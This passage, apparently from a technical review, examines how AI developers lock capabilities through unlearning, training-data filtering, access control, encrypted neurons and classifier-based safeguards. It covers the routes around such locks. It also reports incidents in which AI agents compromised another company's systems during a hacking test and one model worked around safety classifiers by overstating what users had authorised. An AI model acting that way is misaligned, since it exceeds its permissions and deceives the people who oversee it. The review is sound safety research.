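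This precision suits a copyright or privacy claim better than a capability lock. A publisher may want one article removed and not mind if the model knows the same facts from elsewhere. But if ten papers describe a dangerous method, switching off one of them, or even all ten, could leave the method in the shared neurons. To lock the method, the developer would have to treat the whole field as a single source.

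Ghosal and colleagues tried something similar with the seven Harry Potter books, treating them as one source alongside 5,000 groups of web pages. With the books' sinks switched off, the model relearned the text at about the same rate as a model trained without the books. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed NPO within ten steps. But the shared neurons could still learn about Harry Potter from web pages that mentioned him. The researchers leave open how to handle a request that doesn't match a source chosen in advance, and how to keep the separation intact through later training.

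### Checking where knowledge is stored

Gradient masks can also help researchers test whether unlearning changes the weights that hold the knowledge. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which weights those are. Using another method to find them would only show whether the two methods agree.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing which weights would store the knowledge. They continued training two open models, with one and seven billion parameters, on text that included invented people's personal details, such as phone numbers and driver's licences. They split the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They marked three of the groups to be forgotten and the rest to be kept, so they could check whether an unlearning method had changed the right weights.

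Leading unlearning methods did well when judged by the model's answers, but they poorly targeted the weights that held the details they were meant to erase, and attacks could bring those details back. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted the changes to the correct weights, even a simple gradient-based method erased the details well and resisted the attacks. The result agrees with Kodama and colleagues' finding that, in very small networks, unlearning a rule barely altered the weights that encoded it.

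It also strengthens the case for choosing a location during training, the only time a developer can know it for certain. However, a phone number is an isolated fact that a model can store almost anywhere, while skill in virology draws on chemistry, statistics and much else that the rest of the model needs. Knowing which parts of the model the virology papers changed would therefore not necessarily reveal everything the skill depends on.

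## Does a capability stay away once its training data is withheld?

Withholding training data weakens a capability and delays it, but seldom prevents it permanently. A model can learn part of the capability from the rest of its data, and someone who has the withheld material can teach it the remainder later. The same limit applies to removable modules, because Roland and colleagues judge GRAM by how closely it matches a model trained on filtered data. If filtering only delays a capability, then deleting a module, even when it works as well as filtering, also only delays it.

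### What filtering achieves at first

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages with the medical text removed. They counted virology and immunology as medicine and wanted to keep the rest of biology. In one version they dropped whole documents, and in another they replaced only the medical tokens with a placeholder. A model trained on the unfiltered data could match the largest token-filtered model's loss on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

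The token-filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams. When asked how adults get botulism, one of them gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes. The gap between filtered and ordinary models widened with model size, as it did for GRAM.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to a real hazard, at a larger scale. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and screened the documents using a list of terms drawn from the WMDP forget set. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents used in the main phase of training. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of WMDP-Bio answers, with no measurable loss on subjects outside biology.

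The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times more than the best earlier safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles restored none of the withheld capability. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands.

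### Withholding one skill at a time

These experiments show how far a filtered model falls behind, but not how much of a skill it learns from other data. Marosi and Antal (2026) measured this directly in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. Their main experiments used models that predict the next move in chess games. The skill was getting the king out of check, which comes up on about 7% of boards. They left the games intact but stopped the models from learning to predict some or all of the replies to check.

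The researchers compared models with the same background loss, which is the prediction error on everything except the withheld skill. This loss falls as a model improves, so matching it separates the effect of the missing examples from general progress at chess.

They describe the skill in odds. A model that gives legal escapes four times as much probability as moves that leave the king under attack has odds of 4. Suppose a model learns from a share $f$ of the skill's examples. If its odds in a given position combine what those examples teach with what the rest of the data teaches, then

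$$\mathrm{odds}(f) = f\,\mathrm{odds}(1) + (1-f)\,\mathrm{odds}(0)$$

Dividing by $\mathrm{odds}(1)$ and taking the logarithm gives the change in log odds compared with a model that had all the examples:

$$\ln\left(\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}\right), \qquad \frac{\tau}{1+\tau} = \frac{\mathrm{odds}(0)}{\mathrm{odds}(1)}$$

Here $\tau$ measures how much the rest of the data supports the skill, relative to how much the skill's own examples add. In chess, $\tau$ fell from about 0.15 in weak models to about 0.015 in the strongest.

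With every example withheld, $f = 0$. At $\tau = 0.15$, the log-odds change by ln(0.15 / 1.15), or about −2.0, which leaves the model with 13% of the ordinary model's odds. At $\tau = 0.015$, they change by ln(0.015 / 1.015), or about −4.2, which leaves 1.5%. If a tenth of the examples stay in the training data, the changes are only −1.5 and −2.2. Filtering that misses even a small share of the examples is therefore considerably weaker, especially in a stronger model.

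These figures apply to a single position. A score that pools many positions changes only about 55–67% as much, so a change of −4.2 becomes roughly −2.3 to −2.8.

The formula needed only one model trained on all the examples and one trained on none to predict the results of 15 small chess models, with a typical error of 0.039 in log odds. It also worked fairly well for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 30% of the statements naming countries' capitals, with an error of 0.14. It was much less accurate for six other skills, including the forced pass in the board game Othello and closing rings in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text. Its errors on those skills ranged from 0.26 to 1.7 unless Marosi and Antal fitted it to each skill.

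### A delay rather than a removal

Chess models still learned to respond to check when their training data kept only a tenth of the replies to check. They reached the same level as models trained on all the replies, but later, when their background loss was about 0.3–0.5 nats lower. This delay hardly changed between models of 10 million and 3 billion parameters, so Marosi and Antal could use small models to predict it in large ones.

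Even models that never learned from a reply to check had much of the ability to answer one. They could choose well among the legal replies but had not fully learned that they had to get out of check. One with 64 million parameters put about half of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king hadn't been in check. Among the legal replies, though, its top choice matched the player's move in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the ordinary model and 30% for guessing. Models trained only on games without any checks did about equally well.

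Another test used two boards and the same two king moves, with a different move legal on each board. A 163-million-parameter model whose training data contained no checks preferred the legal move on both boards in 78% of pairs, compared with 93–97% for ordinary models. The withheld examples therefore taught the ordinary models something that the rest of the games did not.

### The cost of getting the skill back

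To restore a skill, Marosi and Antal returned the missing examples partway through training. They counted all the tokens the model then needed to reach a fixed level and compared this with the number a new model of the same size needed from scratch. In chess, the best checkpoint of each training run needed at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens the new model needed.

That figure excludes a 50-step warm-up on data without replies to check. The warm-up restored the running averages of earlier gradients kept by the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Including it raises the figure to 3.1–7.5%. The figure without the warm-up is more relevant to someone short of restricted data, and the figure with it to someone short of computing time.

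A good model might learn any new rule quickly. To test this, the researchers made a control rule by swapping the move labels in replies to check according to a fixed pattern. Models trained from scratch took almost exactly as long to learn this rule as the true one, but the partly trained models took 2.4 to 16 times as long. Part of the speedup was therefore specific to the true rule, though the earlier training also made the arbitrary rule much faster to learn. At the best checkpoints, learning the true rule took at most 0.78% of the tokens needed from scratch, and even 16 times that is only about 12%.

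Models needed far fewer tokens to learn the withheld skill as they improved. A chess model without the skill needed about 30% of the tokens required from scratch at the background loss where an ordinary model first reaches the target level. For each unit by which the ordinary model's log odds exceeded the target's, this share fell about tenfold in chess and web text, and fourfold in SMILES. For example, if the target is a probability of 0.6 and the ordinary model has reached 0.8, the difference in log odds is about 1, so a chess model without the skill would need about 3% of the tokens required from scratch.

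A low test score is a poor guide to how hard it would be to teach a model the withheld skill. Among models that scored near the bottom on that skill, ranking pairs by score gave the right order of difficulty only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Ranking them by the ordinary model's progress gave the right order 85% of the time. So if two filtered models both fail a virology exam, a developer can't assume they would be equally hard to teach.

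Chess models that had never learned the skill needed 5–20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had learned and then lost it, which fits the evidence on relearning after unlearning. This advantage depends on the filter catching nearly all the relevant data. Small chess models that had learned from 3% of the replies to check needed a quarter as much training to learn the skill as models that had learned from none.

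### A programming language at seven billion parameters

Marosi and Antal also filtered a whole subject, the programming language Rust, from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, though 3% of the Rust text remained. At the same background loss, the filtered model correctly predicted 52% of the terms that require knowledge of Rust, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model.

When training continued on unfiltered text, the model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Closing nine-tenths of it took 13%. The 2.1% figure makes recovery look easier than it was, because the model had already read 259,000 tokens of Rust that got through the filter. Including those tokens, the model had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model by the time it closed half the gap.

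The model also recovered some practical ability. At the start, 18% of its answers to Rust programming tasks compiled (were valid enough to run), compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After another 500 million tokens of mixed text, 37% of its answers compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

This is hard to reconcile with the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance*. Marosi and Antal note that 300 million tokens was only 0.055% of the training data for that paper's model, while their own model trained on up to 13% more text. But Rust made up only about 0.2% of their text, so half of the gap closed after roughly 20,000 further tokens of Rust. The differences in subject and test probably matter more. Rust resembles other programming languages that remained in the data, and predicting a term of Rust is easier than answering a specialist question about viruses.

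### Why the gap widens while recovery gets cheaper

In chess, the ordinary model's odds of choosing a legal escape grew about fivefold as background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats. The odds for the model trained without the examples also grew, but only 1.5-fold, so the gap between the two models widened.

A separate measure is how much training the filtered model needs to reach a fixed level of the capability. As models improve in general, the filtered model starts closer to that level and learns more from each withheld example added back. A stronger model can therefore be further behind its unfiltered counterpart, yet need less training to recover the capability.

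Marosi and Antal argue that this explains why, in Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap widened with scale while the fine-tuning needed to close it fell as a share of pretraining. The explanation is only partly convincing, because the filtered models had to match unfiltered models of the same size, which also improved with scale. Pretraining grew with model size too, so the share could fall even if recovery took no less data.

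*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also filtered out medical documents, and measured how much medical text a model then needed to match its unfiltered counterpart's loss on such text. The effect of model size depends heavily on whether that amount is counted in tokens or as a share of pretraining data. In tokens, it fell only from 0.13 million at 113 million parameters to 0.10 million at one billion. As a share, it fell about twelvefold, since the larger model had about nine times as much pretraining data.

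Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict missing parts of a protein sequence. All their models, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens. The share needed to match the unfiltered model rose with model size, as did the amount of computing.

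| Study | What it measures | Trend as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Marosi and Antal | Gap to an ordinary model with the same background loss | Widens |
| Marosi and Antal | Training needed to reach a fixed level, relative to training from scratch | Falls |
| Rathi and Radford | Fine-tuning needed to match the unfiltered model, as a share of pretraining | Falls |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Fine-tuning needed to match the unfiltered model, in tokens | Falls slightly |
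| Maiwald and colleagues | Fine-tuning needed to match the unfiltered model, as a share of pretraining | Rises |

For misuse, the fixed level is the more useful measure because an attacker needs a model that is good enough for a particular task, whether or not it matches the one the developer could have built. Even full recovery cost only about $47–79 in processor time for the largest protein model.

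Glarou and Jaggi found that developers can make recovery harder if, besides withholding data, they train the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. They did this for one step in every 50 training steps. At one billion parameters, it raised the amount of text needed for recovery about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, which is still only a few hundred research papers at about 6,000 tokens each. The method also hurt the model's answers to biology questions slightly more than filtering alone did.

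### When the prompt supplies the missing information

A filtered model may regain a capability without retraining if the user supplies the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts from the WMDP forget set. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer, even though they had not learned the facts in training.

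Circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations on forbidden text, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But no defence, alone or combined with others, withstood an attack that first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

The test is designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so passing it doesn't show that a filtered model could combine dozens of papers into a working plan. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the answer, a person could use the tool without the model. That argument is weaker when the model can search, compare and interpret far more papers than the user could.

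Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that larger models could learn dangerous skills from a few examples in the prompt, or from the few documents that a filter misses, which might make filtering less effective beyond some model size. They suggest that such a model would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, giving a monitor more chances to notice. This helps only where a provider can read the model's reasoning.

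A provider can also use this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without dual-use knowledge and connecting it to a restricted database for trusted users. This would be a lock in the full sense. Trusted users would get a model that can look up virology, though it might not reason about the subject as well as a model trained on it.

### From chess to hazardous skills

Chess is well suited to learning a withheld skill from other data, because the rules are the same whether or not the king is in check, and most of what a player needs to escape check appears in ordinary positions. When Marosi and Antal also withheld positions in which a move would expose the king to attack, the estimated support for the skill from other data fell by 63%. Withholding random groups of positions reduced it by only 19% or 33%. A wider filter can therefore remove more of the support, but in biology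 it would also remove more of what a vaccine laboratory needs.

Capital cities have the opposite limitation, because each is a separate fact. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France does little to reveal the capital of Peru. Hazardous work requires such facts, but also the ability to combine them, choose between methods and find out why an experiment failed. Nobody has measured how much a model's other training data supports those abilities. Doing so with this method would require training one model with the hazardous material and another without it.

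*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 review, concludes that filtering training data seems more durable for entire fields of science than for niche topics. It leaves open whether larger models will need wider filters, and when harmless data is enough to teach a dangerous capability.

Of these studies, the protein experiment tested the skill closest to a hazardous one. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data made predictions about mutations much worse for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but hardly changed them for the family that includes influenza. The filtered model may have learned enough from other proteins, or the unfiltered model may have predicted mutations in this family poorly to begin with. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for the second explanation, since filtering generally did more damage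 where the unfiltered model had been better.

All the estimates of what it takes to recover a capability assume that someone has the missing data. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining that data to be the main obstacle, because a good dataset on a dangerous subject takes money and expertise to assemble. The data is hard to obtain if the crucial material is secret or scattered, but much easier if the filter removed published papers.

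## When does access control make a lock meaningful?

Access control makes a lock meaningful when it leaves a user no easier way to get the same capability. Someone who wants the virology that a provider has locked could switch off the lock, train the capability back into the model, find an unlocked copy, pose as an approved user, get help from one, or turn to another model. If route $i$ would cost that person $c_i$ in money, time and risk, the protection is only as strong as

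$$C = \min_i c_i$$

because they can pick the cheapest route. Suppose retraining the model would cost 5,000 dollars and borrowing someone's account 100. A lock that made retraining ten times as expensive would then make no difference. Research on locks mostly tries to make the lock harder to evade or the capability harder to retrain, so the access arrangement has to deal with the other routes.

### Conditions for a lock that binds

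A lock is meaningful only if the operator runs the model, because anyone else who runs it can leave out a clamp, an adapter or a filter. The operator must also either prevent users from retraining the model or ensure that any retrained version they get still has the lock.

Unapproved users must also be unable to get the unlocked weights. A provider that unlocks a capability for some customers has to keep an unlocked copy somewhere, and a thief who takes it goes from the lowest level of access to the highest in one step. If approved users and the public share one set of weights, every server that answers the public holds the full capability. With a removable module like GRAM's, a provider could keep the module off the public servers and guard the few machines that hold it. Publishing the weights gives everyone the same access as the thief, although a developer who plans to publish can delete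 the module or filter the training data first.

A lock that applies only to customers also offers no protection against what the model does in the developer's own tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) discusses an incident in which the company's agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented this. When it later simulated the test with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without those safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of trials, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

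Identity checks have to take place outside the conversation. Wybitul points out that a user can make up anything they type, including a job at a vaccine laboratory, and the model is a poor judge of such claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. Anthropic's internal monitoring also found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The permission check therefore has to be one the model can't alter or influence by what it says.

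The provider must also prevent approved users from sharing or pooling their permissions. It can look for one account in use in two countries at once, but it can't stop an approved user from reading an answer out to a colleague. Pooling is harder to detect because each person stays within their own permissions. If one user may ask about growing a pathogen and another about purifying it, together they have both halves of the procedure. Even if a provider manages all this, the lock achieves little when an equally capable model is available elsewhere without restrictions.

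### What binds at each level of access

The table applies these conditions to the main kinds of lock, with unlearning included for comparison.

| Method | User sends queries | User fine-tunes through a service | User holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Binds unless it misses a disguised request | Binds, because the provider still checks the traffic | Doesn't bind |
| Clamp | Binds when its trigger recognises the subject | Slows recovery if the provider keeps it attached | Doesn't bind |
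| Refusal adapter | Binds for most prompts | Untested in Locket | Doesn't bind unless merged, and then weakly |
| Unlearning | Suppresses most direct answers | Binds only if the provider retests and repeats it | Binds until the user retrains the model |
| Removable module | Binds while switched off | Binds until customer data teaches the subject again | Binds only if deleted, and until the user retrains the model |
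| Encrypted neurons | Unnecessary, because the provider can withhold them | Unnecessary for the same reason | Binds as long as the readable part can't do the task |

When users can only send queries, the choice between locks depends mainly on how reliably each lock recognises forbidden requests and how often it interferes with harmless ones. A filter has a practical advantage here because the provider can update it without changing the model.

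When a customer fine-tunes a model through a service, a filter keeps working because the filter is outside the weights that the customer's data can change. A refusal adapter may become less reliable, since it learned to recognise requests from the original model's activations. A provider could avoid some of the risk by fine-tuning with the restricted module switched off, but it would still have to keep forbidden material out of the customer's data.

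Once users hold the weights, a lock can work only by making part of the capability absent or unreadable.

### Checking the person as well as the question

Wybitul proposes a system that refuses ambiguous requests by default and lets users unlock particular kinds of knowledge by proving who they are. The first of its four parts is a set of content categories, which experts would define by splitting a field into components. For a dangerous pathogen, the components might be obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and using the specialised equipment. The experts would judge how often each component serves harmless and harmful purposes, and set its risk level accordingly. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it lists the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

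Each category then gets a verification requirement. In Wybitul's illustration, basic biology is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing technique CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A one-time identity check costs less than two dollars per user. It leaves a record for investigators and may deter people who don't want one, but it doesn't show that someone is trustworthy. The biosafety certificates would be the ones governments already issue for handling dangerous pathogens.

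The system also has to classify what the model is writing. Wybitul considers separate models for different groups, ordinary classifiers, and a more inventive design that combines the classifier with the lock.

In the combined design, a developer would first make a model unlearn the restricted subjects, then train a new model to imitate it, using gradient routing to put each subject in its own expert module. The new model would activate a module, such as the one for virology, only when an answer required it. A separate mechanism would detect the activation, check the user's permissions and stop the answer if the user wasn't authorised. An attacker who disguised a question well enough to keep the module off would also lose access to the knowledge inside it.

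This design is attractive because an attacker who evaded the detector would not get the module's help. But Wybitul describes it as entirely theoretical, and it works only if the rest of the model can't answer without the module. The module would also have to stay off for ordinary biology, or people such as schoolteachers would need a biosafety certificate to ask routine questions.

The last part of the framework is the response. If the classifier's confidence is high, the system can refuse and tell the user which verification they need. If its confidence is low, the system can answer but keep a fuller log and review the output more closely. Wybitul also mentions answering with a steered model, which is where a clamp could fit.

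The case for the framework is strongest for requests that providers already refuse. A legitimate user can accept the refusal or complete the verification, so nobody is worse off if the checks keep attackers out. For requests that providers currently answer, the checks inconvenience everyone, but someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions then needs credentials as well as clever wording. However, dividing a field into finer categories also gives a group more ways to share out the credentials among its members, and the framework evaluates each person's access separately.

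### Who would meet the checks

Wybitul estimates how many people would notice a deliberately crude version of the system, which asks for verification on every query about pathogens. The estimate uses the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of one million anonymised conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude, grouped by topic. Topics whose descriptions contain fragments such as "virus", "microb" or "immune" make up 0.85% of the conversations, and all of biology makes up 2.98%. For comparison, Wybitul cites a rate of about 0.5% for mistaken refusals of harmless queries by Constitutional Classifiers, a filter developed at Anthropic.

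The figure is a reasonable upper bound for pathogen biology among those users, since fragments such as "neuro" and "cell" also match topics unrelated to pathogens. But other dangerous fields would need their own checks, and the dataset excludes companies that use Claude through the API, where professional laboratories may be more common. The figure is also an average, and the burden would fall unevenly. A virologist would need verification to use the model for most of their work, while most people would never see a check. Once verified, the virologist wouldn't have to prove their identity again for every question.

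Verification also creates a new risk by linking real identities to requests. A list of who asked about which pathogens would be valuable to a hostile government or a rival laboratory. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and logging tools that summarise use without exposing individual conversations. Providers are already keeping more data for security reasons. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use its most capable models, to manage malicious activity.

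The other main drawback is that access control would disadvantage researchers without recognised credentials. Some countries don't issue the relevant certificates, so a competent scientist there could lose access while a less careful colleague elsewhere keeps it. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and approving such people by hand in the meantime. A provider can also restrict access by country, either for security or because its programme has only just begun. tbreak, a technology site, reports that Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of organisations in the United States.

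### Encrypting the neurons that a user may not use

A hospital may want to run a model on its own computers, perhaps to keep patient records in-house. The developer then needs a lock that works on a machine someone else controls. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes encrypting parts of the model before sending it out. The hospital would receive the whole file but only the keys for medical work, so it couldn't use the model to write code.

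The developer first measures how active each neuron is on examples of each task. If $I(t,n)$ is the average absolute activation of neuron $n$ on task $t$, the neuron's score for that task is

$$S(t,n) = I(t,n) - \lambda \max_{t' \neq t} I(t',n)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for being active on other tasks. Take $\lambda = 1$ and a neuron with an average activation of 0.9 on code and at most 0.2 on anything else. It scores 0.7 for code. Another neuron averages 1.0 on code but 0.9 on health, so it scores only 0.1, even though it is more active on code. The developer takes the highest-scoring neurons for each task until their combined score reaches a set share of the total. Wang and colleagues say that about 15% of a model's neurons is enough to control a task.

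Some neurons still end up on the lists for two tasks. Each overlap has its own key, available to anyone authorised for either task. Neurons on no list share a common key, available to anyone authorised for at least one task. A hospital authorised for health can therefore read the health neurons, every neuron that health shares with another task, and the neurons on no list.

The developer encrypts the weights with AES, a fast and widely used cipher, and protects the AES keys with a slower method, attribute-based encryption. This attaches a rule to each key, such as "institution is a hospital and licence is valid", and only someone whose credentials satisfy the rule can recover the key. The user decrypts the permitted neurons and deletes the rest, because their still-encrypted weights would act as random numbers in the network.

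The main practical advantage is that the developer can change permissions without the user downloading the model again. For OPT-6.7B, an open model with five tasks to control, encrypting the 6.4-gigabyte file took a little over two minutes. Granting a new permission took the developer 0.006 seconds and required sending 694 bytes. The user then needed between 45 seconds and nearly three minutes to decrypt the model again.

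### How well the encryption suppressed a task

Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that the method keeps accuracy below 25% on unauthorised tasks and reduces it by at most 2% on authorised ones. Their detailed results are more mixed. In the table for Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, an asterisk marks a task the user was not authorised to use.

| Tasks withheld | Health | Email | Code | Mathematics | Stories |
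|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 63.0% | 82.0% | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| Health | 28.5%* | 63.2% | 80.9% | 86.5% | 60.5% |
| Health and mathematics | 27.0%* | 60.6% | 78.2% | 47.0%* | 59.3% |
| Health and code | 27.8%* | 60.0% | 50.8%* | 85.0% | 59.4% |
| Health, email and code | 21.6%* | 29.4%* | 36.7%* | 82.7% | 56.0% |

Only one of the eight withheld scores was below 25%, and scores on authorised tasks fell by up to about four percentage points. The results were more consistent on OPT-6.7B, where withheld tasks scored between 22% and 29%. A user with no permissions scored zero on every task because the whole model stayed encrypted.

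These percentages are the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly. The model chooses from many thousands of tokens, so a score of 25% is above chance, unlike on a four-option exam. Wang and colleagues argue that any model trained on a lot of text will get some tokens right, and that a model can lose a skill long before its score reaches zero. For example, they asked Gemma for code that could be used in ransomware. The full model wrote it, while the version without permission for code produced nothing meaningful. On a collection of malicious programs, accuracy fell from 59% to 15%.

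The tasks were also easy to tell apart. They included company emails, children's stories and programs from GitHub, and the "mathematics" examples came from a physics dataset. Wang and colleagues say that closely related skills, such as writing Python and writing Java, should count as a single task. Separating dangerous virology from harmless biology would be at least as hard as separating those two. The number of tasks is also limited, because each needs enough neurons of its own. If every task required a separate 15% of the model, only six would fit.

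### What the cryptography proves

Wang and colleagues prove that if both ciphers are secure, nobody can read a neuron without a key that opens it. Users also can't combine their keys to derive a key that none of them was entitled to. For example, a user authorised for health and another authorised for stories can't together work out the key to the neurons specific to code.

The guarantee depends on using the ciphers correctly, and the published description raises doubts about that. Wang and colleagues say that an attacker would have to search $2^{128}$ possible keys, but their algorithm generates 64-bit keys, which would leave only $2^{64}$. This may be a slip, since AES has no 64-bit version. The algorithm also starts the cipher's counter at each neuron's number. In this mode, AES produces a block of random-looking data for each counter value and combines it with the weights. Two nearby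 neurons with the same key would share most of that data unless something else made it differ, and an attacker could then learn about both by comparing them. A careful implementation could fix both problems.

Even perfect encryption protects only the neurons that stay encrypted, and the readable ones may still have the capability. The proof assumes that each task has its own separate set of neurons and that removing this set brings performance below a chosen threshold. Researchers can check this only by testing the model, and a partly decrypted model could do better than its test result with a different prompt or after further training.

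Retraining is the most serious threat. Wang and colleagues assume that the model is fully accessible to the user, who could therefore fine-tune the readable neurons. They tested prompts and attempts to extract training data, but these tests don't show how much fine-tuning would restore the task. Their method selects neurons after ordinary training has spread the knowledge through the model. Unlearning also starts from such a model, and unlearned models have often recovered their knowledge quickly. Encryption would protect the capability better if it were applied to a module that had held it from the start of training, as in GRAM.

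The developer also cannot take a key back. Wang and colleagues imagine a family device that disables certain tasks when a child uses it. This works if the device enforces the restriction, but an adult who once had permission could have saved the decrypted weights and could give them to anyone. A provider that runs the model itself can end someone's access the same day.

Users can pool their access here too, since the proof covers only groups who want a task that none of their members may use. If one user has permission for health and another for code, they can combine their decrypted neurons to get both, and a group whose members together hold every permission can rebuild the whole model. Wang and colleagues leave these cases to the developer's access policy or to a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read.

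Such an environment would also stop users from copying keys or fine-tuning the weights. But if it worked as intended, users would again be sending queries to a model that someone else controls. A clamp, an adapter or a filter inside the protected area could then restrict users too, so encrypting individual neurons would add much less.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

The most advanced commercial systems already restrict capabilities by user. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. The two have identical weights, but Mythos has looser biology safeguards for members of a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic said that Mythos would soon be included in a similar programme for cybersecurity.

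On Fable 5.1, a probe first reads the model's internal activations, without changing them, to flag conversations about cybersecurity. A second language model, trained as a classifier, then decides whether to block each flagged conversation, based on its own assessment and the probe's result. This reduces computation because the slower classifier runs only on flagged conversations.

When the system blocks a request, Fable 5.1 usually hands it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. This limits the damage from false alarms, because a user whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets an answer from a good model, instead of a refusal or the confident mistake that a clamp might cause. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the classifiers fired consistently, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

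The drawback is that every public conversation runs on a model with the full capability, and only the classifiers keep users from reaching it. Anthropic describes getting around them as extremely difficult but not impossible. It has also kept a wide safety margin, so the classifiers block some harmless work. Through Claude Security, enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.1 without individual vetting. The product scans their code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review. This restricts the capability by purpose instead of by user, since customers get the repairs but can't use the model freely.

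### OpenAI's restricted access to Astra

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published the same day Anthropic's models were released, it concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It therefore decided to offer Astra for advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers, then to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

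An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and companies that already had trusted access, but the company declined to name them. In August, OpenAI had introduced two levels of Daybreak access for approved defenders and a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). The wider release of Astra began on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get it first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT users and developers.

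The general version of Astra can review code for security problems and write patches, but it refuses to produce working demonstrations of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). To enforce this, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse, added classifiers that check conversations and activations, and looks for abuse afterwards. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's own collection of attempts to get around the rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Trained refusal alone is a weak lock because it would let through the remaining 8.5%, though those attempts would still have to get past the other safeguards.

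OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky and monitors more of those users' activity, which makes it harder to split a harmful project across several conversations. Splitting the project across several people would still be easier. OpenAI warned that the system might also slow or stop harmless work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### The lock that Anthropic withdrew

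These published systems read activations, filter conversations, train the model to refuse, and send requests to weaker models. None of them suppresses a capability by clamping internal features. The nearest thing to an internal lock in a commercial product was a safeguard that lasted about two days on Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it wanted to avoid helping other companies build powerful AI without adequate safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes the original description, in which Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on such work through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Steering vectors change the activations, as a clamp does, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning includes adapters. It is unclear from this wording which of these methods Anthropic used.

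Users would not have known when the safeguard was active. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers objected strongly, even though Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Many of the complaints concerned the secrecy. A researcher who received a deliberately weakened answer could waste days on it or draw a false conclusion about the model. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still have used its best model for the same kind of research, so the restriction could have increased its lead over everyone else.

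Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. By 11 June, such requests went to an Opus model instead, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. The company also told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

Anthropic withdrew the steering because of how it treated users, so the episode doesn't show whether steering works at this scale. It suggests that an internal lock needs a visible sign that it is on. A provider can easily add one when a separate trigger activates the lock, but a permanent clamp that quietly lowers the quality of some answers has no activation to report. Howard's objection would remain even with a perfect notice, since access control lets the provider decide who counts as trustworthy, including when it is competing with the people it restricts.

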